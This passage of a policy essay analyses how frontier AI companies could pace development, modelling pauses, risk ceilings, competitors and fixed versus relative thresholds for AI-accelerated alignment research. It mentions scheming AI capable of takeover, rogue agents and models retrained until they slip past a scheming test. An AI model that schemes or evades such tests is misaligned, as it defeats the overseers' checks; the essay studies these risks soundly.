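| Safety research productivity by the end | Knowledge that survives to the end | Best month to start the pause | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best time |
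|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting makes a noticeable difference only when both changes happen together, and then it lowers the risk by about another three percentage points. If the time between the milestones is 36 months instead of 18, the gain doubles to about six points and the best time to start is month 26.

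A threefold improvement is modest, though, for a plan that relies on AI to do alignment research. In the earlier example, where the speed-up doubled every six months, alignment research became eight times as fast over 18 months. Gan's timing results do not show whether waiting would be best with an improvement that large. The basic scenario is also pessimistic about the ratio of alignment speed-up to capability speed-up, since it assumes that better AI makes capability research ten times as fast on the same chips but does not make safety research any more productive.

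It is just as uncertain how much early knowledge will remain useful. Tests designed for current models may not work on later ones, but good methods for judging research or running experiments could apply to many generations of models.

A company must also stay below the ceiling while it waits. Suppose the ceiling is 0.15 a month, about three times its level in the basic scenario, and safety research has both of the features that favour waiting. A year-long pause then works only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. If the company starts earlier, too much of its knowledge fades before it builds the most dangerous models. If it starts later, it has already exceeded the ceiling.

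There are also political reasons to begin early. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing would be good from around the Automated Coder onwards. But it warns that a government planning to wait until then might change its mind, or might still be debating whether the milestone had arrived when AI reached a more dangerous one.

Gan also considers the case where safety research achieves nothing. Minimum shares then raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends longer with dangerous models. A year-long pause at the start still lowers the risk by 4.7 points, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the company later passes through the most dangerous levels more quickly. This result depends on the assumption that moving twice as fast only doubles the step hazard per month. If very fast progress is disproportionately dangerous,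 catching up after a pause could increase the risk.

### How far the results depend on the assumptions

Gan recalculates the required productivity under different assumptions. In the table, 1 always stands for the value fitted to that version of the scenario.

| Version | No plan works below | Learning first works from |
|---|---|---|
| Basic scenario | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 36 months between milestones at full speed | 0.50 | 0.59 |
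| Safety research becomes three times as productive | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| Half of early knowledge is lost | 0.49 | 1.07 |

The gap between the two limits is narrow in the first two versions and wide in the others. If AI makes safety research three times as productive, a plan that postpones more of the research might succeed at a productivity well below 0.64, but Gan has not found one. If half of early knowledge is lost, the plan of learning first fails even at the fitted productivity.

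Many people think a catastrophe is less likely than 75%. Gan repeats the calculation with 25%, 10% and 5%. The limits stay at 0.57 and 0.69 because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion, from 4.92% a month at 75% to 0.18% at 5%. A less worried government that kept the original ceiling would be making a promise that is much easier to keep.

The 40% guess has more influence, because Gan uses it to estimate how much a month of research achieves. If the limit on risk would have cut the chance of catastrophe only to 60%, Gan's formulas, with the ceiling unchanged, give a minimum learning time of about 31.5 months instead of 17.2, so no plan could finish within 30 months. The AI Futures Project called its figures examples and said it was highly uncertain how difficult alignment would be.

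A ceiling on the monthly hazard also does little to limit the total risk. A company that stayed exactly at Gan's ceiling for all 30 months would have a 77% chance of causing a catastrophe. Learning first has a much lower chance only because it keeps the hazard far below the ceiling most of the time.

If safety research is unproductive, slowing down to stay under the ceiling may even raise a company's overall risk, because the company faces a smaller hazard for many more months. In one simulation, Gan sets productivity to a quarter of the fitted value and rescales the hazards to keep the full-speed risk at 75%. Staying under the ceiling then raises the risk to 95%, and AI arrives up to 52 months late. In another, Gan halves the fitted productivity and leaves the hazards unchanged. The ceiling then lowers the risk from 93.5% at full speed to 88%, but the delay is still almost 33 months. Both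 simulations miss the 12-month deadline by a wide margin.

In the basic scenario, the danger ends when the company reaches Top-Expert-Dominating AI, because Gan supposes that an AI still under control at that point could help align its successors. But such an AI might be able to build the next system without being able to align it, as leogao fears. When Gan adds danger after the end of the period, late slowdowns look better, because there is still plenty of danger that knowledge gained near the end can reduce.

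The paper is a preprint. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulations and edit the text, and reports checking all of it. Readers can verify the 0.57 limit in a few lines, but checking the simulated percentages requires rerunning the code.

### Adding competitors

The main model represents a rival only as a fixed 12-month deadline. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a foreign competitor that starts six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries. The competitor needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, but would need 4.4 months if it had as much computing power as the leader.

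With a deadline of 4.4 months and the same ceiling, the company in the main model would have 22.4 months instead of 30, and the lowest productivity at which any plan could work would rise from 0.57 to about 0.77. Information security could therefore matter as much as better research, because a rival that cannot copy the leader's discoveries takes longer to catch up.

Adding the rival to the model also changes which rules look good. A ceiling on risk, or a lag on the models used for research, lowers the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the world's overall chance of one. Both rules slow the leader mainly near the end, when the rival can catch up and have very capable AI of its own. Minimum shares spread the delay more evenly.

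The two countries could agree to pause together, and the AI Futures Project thinks international agreements might gain years or even decades. Gan is less optimistic about how long a pause would hold. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a country that cheats can reach the frontier sooner, and the other has less time to respond. In Gan's example, both countries have good reason to keep to the agreement for 18.9 months, or 25.5 months if they also do matching safety research and can verify it.

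Competition within one country may be just as hard to overcome. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three racing companies, each of which gains from arriving first but bears only part of the danger it adds. They take 18 months to get from the Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI. If they could agree on the pace that was best for them as a group, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%. The 51-month delay is over four times as long as the AI Futures Project thinks the United States could delay without an agreement with China.

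A company that slows down alone achieves much less, because its competitors only partly follow. On 29 September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord sets no limit on speed. Audits could reduce the danger by encouraging more safety work, but in the model each company would have as much reason to race as before.

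### Who gives up the computing power

Extra safety research has to take computing power from customers or from capability research, and learning first takes a lot from both. In the version that works at a productivity of 0.69, customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If the government can rule out any productivity below the fitted value, a company can use a less demanding version. It learns for seven and a half months, then gives 21% of its computing power to capability research, 40% to safety and 39% to customers. The five-year loss falls to 4.1%, but the chance of catastrophe is 8% instead of 2%. Good evidence about how productive safety research is would therefore greatly reduce customers' losses, even if it did not make the research any faster.

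Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares taking computing power from customers with taking it from capability research, by how much each reduces the hazard for a given loss to customers. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new level, but customers wait longer for better models and for the computing power that capability research will free up when development is finished. If the company can quickly transfer that freed computing power to customers, delay causes them a large loss, and it is better to take computing power from customers now. If it cannot, perhaps because it built the equipment for training, capability research is the better source.

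Suppose customers give up the equivalent of about two months of service during the period. If the company uses most of the extra safety computing power early, it can lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying AI. In the rules Gan tested, also allowing cuts to capability research lowers the chance by less than one further percentage point. With a larger budget, the loss from each further cut to customer service grows, and slowing capability research becomes the better choice. It is also the better choice for a company that already uses more than about 64% of its computing power for research. Based on one leading AI company's accounts for 2026, at least 73% of its spending on computing power appears to go to things other than paying customers.

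## Fixed and relative definitions compared

Gan's regulator sets fixed limits on monthly risk and on delay. To tell whether a company can meet both, the regulator also has to estimate how much safety research the company still needs and how fast that research will go. Developers face a similar choice when they define "useful enough". A fixed definition is easier to write into a policy, but developers need a relative one to tell whether the policy will work.

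### A shorter window with the same threshold

Suppose a company believes ten years of alignment work remain and expects the window to last 24 months. It needs a 5× speed-up to finish in that time, but its policy sets the threshold for useful enough at 10×. If its models reach 10× on the day the window opens and stay there, the company will finish in 12 months, a year before it expects the window to close.

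The company then concludes from new evidence that the window will last only eight months, so the required speed-up rises to 15×. At 10×, its researchers will do 6.7 years of work and leave 3.3 years undone. All these figures are illustrative.

| Window | Required speed-up | Work done at 10× | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 5× | 10 years in the first 12 months | Finishes 12 months early |
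| 18 months | 6.7× | 10 years in the first 12 months | Finishes 6 months early |
| 12 months | 10× | 10 years | Finishes on the last day |
| 8 months | 15× | 6.7 years | Needs 4 more months |

The new forecast does not change the company's models or its policy, and the company has still crossed its 10× threshold. Crossing it is good news with 24 months left but a warning with eight, because the company then has as much help as it once thought it needed and is still on course to fail. If 10× arrived earlier than the company expected, that could suggest a short window, since the same models probably speed up capability research too.

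The company could respond by raising the speed-up to 15×, cutting the remaining work to 6.7 years, or delaying dangerous capability by four months. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could wait about a year before China caught up, which is much longer than this delay. A company that looked only at its fixed threshold would have no reason to consider any of these three options.

The forecast revisions of November 2026 gave companies a reason to recalculate in this way. A company that already found its AI useful and, based on Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, planned on having until the end of 2028 would have counted on about 26 months. One of the new methods predicted July 2027, only eight months away. Lifland and colleagues concluded that it was incredibly urgent to pause or substantially slow frontier development, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international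 agreement.

The next revision could lengthen the window again. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi points out that a small change in how fast an exponential trend accelerates can greatly change when something happens. If the company's estimate of the window recovered to 20 months, the required speed-up would drop to 6×, and 10× would again look like more than enough. A company that reorganised its research after every such change would waste some of the time it had left.

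### Five tests

| Test | Fixed definition | Relative definition |
|---|---|---|
| Can people observe it? | Partly, if they agree on a measure | Only with estimates of W and T as well |
| Does it survive a change of forecast? | The number stays the same but its implications change | The number changes but its implications stay the same |
| Can it trigger a commitment? | Yes, if the company keeps its policy | Only if the company settles beforehand who makes the estimates |
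| Can an interested party bend it? | Yes, by choosing the measure or rewriting the policy | Yes, and also by adjusting W or T |
| Can people use it to judge whether the plan will work? | No | Yes, if the estimates are good |

Even a fixed level is hard to observe when people have not agreed what to measure. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's staff described a twelvefold productivity gain in October, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Over the past year, the company's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before. Neither figure measures alignment research. If a policy set a threshold of 10× without naming a measure, a company could claim to have passed it based on its staff's reported productivity while falling far short on benchmark progress.

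Even a more careful company survey can mislead. In a review published in May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. One reason was a survey of how staff used the company's models, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, the granularity of its questions and how Anthropic framed them.

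Outsiders also depend on what a company lets them see. Infobae reports that METR, in its November report, acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that METR's own team disagreed to some extent. Readers had to take less on trust a few months earlier, when METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed how AI agents might go rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. That report stated that nobody had redacted anything important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

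A relative definition requires measuring speed-up, as a fixed definition does, but it also requires two quantities that nobody can observe because they depend on the future. Fixed definitions are therefore clearly easier to measure, though the advantage is smaller than their precise numbers make it seem.

Fixed definitions also make better triggers, because a company can decide its response in advance. If it promised to slow down once it could no longer expect to finish in time, it would have to resolve an argument about W just when it had the most to lose by slowing down.

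But a fixed trigger works only while the company keeps it. In September 2023, Anthropic defined its third safety level, ASL-3, and promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude 4 Opus with ASL-3 protections but had not fully defined ASL-4. Anthropic said an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that its current policy included capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered detailed tests to warn of that level.

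The present policy may bind the company even less. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi notes that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, and calls it a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. He thinks its most important parts are the regular risk reports, the published safety roadmap, and the points at which senior executives, the board and the company's trust can veto a big advance in capability.

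Still, a company that rewrites a fixed threshold leaves evidence. Obsolete could compare the 2023 policy with its successor, and Anthropic had posted a marked-up copy that discussed the change. Under a relative definition, a company can get the same result without changing any rule. In the eight-month case, it could lower its estimate of the remaining work from ten years to six and a half, and its 10× speed-up would then be enough. Outsiders would find it very hard to prove the new estimate wrong.

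People who want a pause also have a reason to distort the estimates, and they can raise W just as easily. A company's incentives may also conflict. NDTV reports that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later in November, in what could be the largest such offering ever. Investors might welcome evidence that AI was speeding up the company's research, while regulators might treat the same evidence as a reason to intervene.

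Relative definitions address whether the plan will work, and that advantage may outweigh all this. Under a fixed definition, a company could measure its 10× speed-up perfectly, publish the result and keep every promise attached to it, and still have 3.3 years of work left when AI became dangerous.

### Can anyone estimate the work and the time?

In every worked example of a relative definition so far, the required speed-up is a guess presented as a calculation, because nobody knows W or T. But a developer that relies on AI to solve alignment in time has already made an assumption about W and T. If it says that 10× will be enough, it is assuming that W / T is no more than 10. Writing down W and T lets other people challenge that assumption.

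Rough ranges can also settle some cases. Suppose experts agree only that 5 to 20 years of work remain and that the window will last 8 to 24 months. The required speed-up is then between 2.5× and 30×. Better estimates are needed only for companies within that range, because a company at 2× will not finish in time under any of these assumptions and one at 40× will finish under all of them.

A company can also work backwards from the speed-up it has. With a 10× speed-up and eight months left, it can do about 6.7 years of work. Its researchers then only have to judge whether the remaining work is more or less than that, which is easier than estimating the amount. If most of them think it would take decades, the speed-up is too small, and the company doesn't need a more exact estimate.

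These replies justify using a relative definition to examine a plan, but it is still a poor rule for enforcing one. In the example, the highest plausible requirement is 12 times the lowest. At 10×, honest people could disagree about whether a company had enough help, and a regulator would struggle to penalise the company for choosing the more convenient answer.

### Rushing and waiting

A relative definition could also give companies an excuse to rush. A company that needs AI to speed up its alignment research 15× but has only reached 10× might argue that it must build stronger AI as quickly as possible to get the rest of the speedup.

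The argument leaves out the effect on the window. Suppose the stronger model raises the speed-up to 15×, but work on it brings dangerous AI closer, cutting the window from eight months to five. The researchers then complete 6.25 years of work instead of the 6.7 they would have completed with the weaker model. Building the stronger model helps only if alignment gains more than capability does, as in the earlier comparison of the two speed-ups. A company with a fixed threshold has at least as much excuse to rush, since it can aim for 10× without considering the window.

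The opposite worry is that people could use a relative definition to justify endless delay. Research often reveals new problems, so someone can always argue that more work remains. They can also ask for more certainty, and no window is long enough for a developer to be completely sure of finishing.

Long delays can still have an end. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that AI Futures Project recommends but does not predict, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Adding ten years to the eight-month window would reduce the required speed-up from 15× to about 0.94×, so researchers could complete the ten years of work without AI. Anyone who wanted to wait longer would have to argue that the ten-year estimate was too low or that new work had appeared.

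Developers can make such arguments easier to judge by stating at the start what they would count as a solution and how likely they need to be to reach one. They can also set a date for reviewing the delay, so that it ends unless somebody makes a new case for it.

Waiting also has downsides that W and T do not include. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) warn in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* that slowing AI is not a decision to take lightly, because more advanced AI could bring faster economic growth and new cures for diseases. A relative definition can help a government work out how long a delay would need to be, but the government still has to decide whether the reduction in risk is worth what people would lose by waiting.

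### When unfinished work still helps

A relative definition treats a company that completes 9.9 of the ten years of work it needs the same as one that does nothing, since neither finishes. That makes sense only if the last part of the work provides all the protection. If risk falls gradually, as in Gan's model, a speed-up that leaves the work unfinished may still prevent a catastrophe.

Suppose the ten years consist of ten separate problems that each take a year, and each unsolved problem adds an independent 5% chance of catastrophe. The results below assume an eight-month window.

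| Speed-up | Problems solved | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No research | 0 | 40% |
| 5× | 3 | 30% |
| 10× | 6 | 19% |
| 15× | 10 | 0% |

Neither 5× nor 10× meets the relative definition, but 10× is still useful to a developer because it cuts the risk by more than half.

Now suppose the ten years of work are all needed to solve a single problem, such as learning to tell whether the first AI capable of a takeover is scheming. If a method that is two thirds complete cannot detect scheming at all, the chance of catastrophe stays at 40% with a speed-up of 5× or 10×, and falls only at 15×. The researchers also need the answer before the company builds that system, because they could not correct the mistake after a successful takeover.

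Real alignment work probably includes both kinds of problem. When a company fixes known failures one at a time, every step seems to help. The automated researchers that Chen and colleagues tested made progress on all ten failures they worked on, and a company would benefit from each improvement even without the others. Better security and monitoring should also help incrementally, since every route that a company closes leaves a misaligned model with fewer options. By contrast, a company that has AI build its next system needs good evidence beforehand that the AI is not scheming, and a method that fails on that model may give it little protection.

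The division also depends on how developers use the results. If a company abandons any model that fails, a test that catches half of all scheming models halves the chance of deploying one. If the company instead retrains each failed model until it passes, it may end up with a scheming model that the test cannot catch, in which case partial progress on the test would have added very little safety.

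A developer can answer this objection by applying the relative definition only to the problems it must solve before the first dangerous system. If these account for five of the ten years, it needs a 7.5× speed-up to solve them in an eight-month window. With a 10× speed-up, it could finish them in six months and spend the other two on work where every bit of progress helps. If they account for eight years, a 10× speed-up is not enough, and the developer has to find more time or accept the danger from those problems and reduce the risk elsewhere.

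### Help by other routes

AI can also improve a developer's chances without doing much alignment research. Suppose AI speeds up risk evaluation, and the evaluators find clear evidence that the next model would be dangerous. If this persuades governments to impose a one-year pause, the eight-month window becomes 20 months and the required speed-up drops from 15× to 6×. A company at 10× would then finish in time without any further increase in the speed of its alignment research.

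Such a change in policy is possible. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that political will could change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world, and that efforts on the necessary scale have many precedents. Governments would also have some leverage, because frontier AI needs large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain. The essay is still fairly pessimistic about domestic regulation, and more so about international restraint.

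Fast progress could also lead to worse decisions. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that it might draw attention to the need for reform but might also push officials towards hasty restrictions that are too broad or unenforceable. Good risk evaluation is valuable partly because it gives officials better information to act on.

The claim that a usefulness threshold matters only if the work gets finished in time should therefore be limited to problems that developers must solve before the first dangerous system. For those problems, faster research is not enough unless someone finishes the work in time or keeps the danger away until it is finished.

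### Combining the two definitions

A developer can use both kinds of definition, since fixed ones make better triggers and relative ones are better for judging a plan. It could keep 10× as the trigger for reorganising its research, and record the estimates of W and T that made 10× seem sufficient. When either estimate changes, it would check whether 10× is still enough. In the worked case, the company would learn on the day it accepted the new forecast that it was four months short.

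When the window is short, it matters how often a company reviews its threshold. Anthropic's policy, as thezvi describes it, provides for a risk report every three to six months. A company that reviewed its threshold every six months might do so only once in an eight-month window. It would do better to recalculate the threshold as soon as an important forecast or its own measurements changed.

The company could also make its estimates harder to manipulate by raising the required speed-up as soon as a revision calls for it, but lowering it only if an outside evaluator agrees. A bad forecast might then make the company too cautious for a few weeks, but the company could not escape a commitment just by becoming more optimistic.

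Stating a probability of finishing makes the effect of a changed forecast less abrupt. Suppose a company at 10× needs 12 months and initially gives a 50% chance to a 24-month window, 30% to a 12-month window and 20% to an eight-month one. Its chance of finishing in time is 80%. If it later gives 20% to the 24-month window and 50% to the eight-month one, that chance falls to 50%. If it had promised to act whenever the chance fell below 75%, it would now have to act, even though it still didn't know how long the window would be.

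Several fixed indicators together can also be more informative than one. Chan and colleagues propose metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and argue that the metrics are most useful in combination. For example, they would worry if a company both used AI for more of its high-stakes decisions and found more defects in AI-generated research. They also suggest tracking whether people's ability to oversee the research keeps up with the oversight it needs. A rising speed-up is less reassuring if people are losing the ability to check the results.

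Someone still has to decide which metric values should trigger action. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) raises the question of what value would indicate too much risk, and notes that Chan and colleagues give no precise limit. It also notes that no current proposal for pacing makes further development depend on evidence that the people responsible understand what they are building. Such a condition would be fixed, but it would remain relevant whether the window was eight months or 24.

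The Institute for Progress, the US think tank where Fist and colleagues work, proposes a version of pacing with an "if-then" structure. Experts would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power away from those activities. The company could use them to spread the benefits of existing AI more widely, or for research that makes further automation safer. This research includes work on the safety of the models and on society's resilience, such as its defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases.

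The idea is partly to help people who disagree about the future cooperate without first having to agree on T. Someone who thinks automation will never speed up AI very much gives up little by accepting a high threshold, since they don't expect anyone to reach it. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion gets a plan in case they are right.

Fist and colleagues want the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop the guidelines with companies and outside experts. The guidelines would cover the thresholds, the response to each one, the amount of human oversight required, and how to divide resources between capability research and safety. They do not argue that companies have already automated enough to justify moving resources, or ask anyone to commit to particular guidelines. If a threshold were crossed, the government would consider a shift in resources, but the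 shift would not be automatic.

The proposal leaves the numbers for later. It also lets companies send resources either to safety research or to spreading existing AI more widely. The latter may be good for customers, but it does not by itself complete any alignment work. In Gan's model, a year-long pause reduced the risk far less when the freed computing power went to customers than when it went to safety research. Policymakers would therefore need something like a relative definition to decide how much of the shifted resources should go to safety research and whether that would be enough.

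A company could build that calculation into an if-then commitment. For instance, it might promise to raise safety research from 5% of its computing power to 25% if its estimated chance of finishing fell below 75%. If the extra research did not bring the estimate back above 75% within a month, the company would stop capability research until the estimate recovered. The trigger would depend on the forecast, but the company would have fixed its response in advance.

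### What developers would have to publish

Outsiders can check a fixed definition with one well-measured number. To apply a relative definition, they would need considerably more from the developer:

- how much AI speeds up its alignment research and its capability research, over the same period and compared with the same pace of unaided work;
- which alignment problems it considers unsolved, how it would recognise a solution to each, and a range for how long the work would take without AI;
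- which of these problems it must solve before the first dangerous system, and which steps AI cannot shorten;
- what capability would make its current precautions inadequate, with probabilities for when its models, including unreleased ones, might reach it;
- what chance of finishing it requires, and what it will do if its estimate falls below that;
- how each of these estimates has changed, and why.

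Companies could start on the first item now. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track the automation of safety research separately from the automation of capability research, and consider AI evaluations and staff surveys the most straightforward ways to do this. Randomised trials, in which some people work with AI and others without, would take significantly more effort.

Fist and colleagues ask companies to disclose much of what outsiders would need to estimate the window. Their list includes how fast each company's models are improving and why, how its internal models compare with its public ones, how often people review or correct AI's work, and how it divides its computing power. It does not include an estimate of how much alignment work remains. They want companies to share this information voluntarily, and would limit legal requirements for public disclosure to risk management.

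Anthropic may soon publish some of the missing information. ETV Bharat reports that McCandlish, in his statement about METR's study, said the company planned to release its own analysis of how fast it was progressing and where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy. That analysis should help readers judge whether Anthropic has crossed its fixed threshold for doubling the pace of research. They would still need an estimate of W to judge whether its alignment research will finish in time.

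Chan and colleagues accept that companies might share sensitive metrics only with auditors or government officials. An evaluator could then examine the full evidence and publish only its own estimate of the chance of finishing. METR's arrangement with Anthropic included a useful safeguard for such cases. According to thezvi, METR was free to disclose how much access it had, that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

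The developer's list of unsolved alignment problems should need less secrecy than the rest. It would do little to help competitors go faster, unlike the details that Anthropic redacted from METR's report, and outside researchers could use it to start work on those problems.
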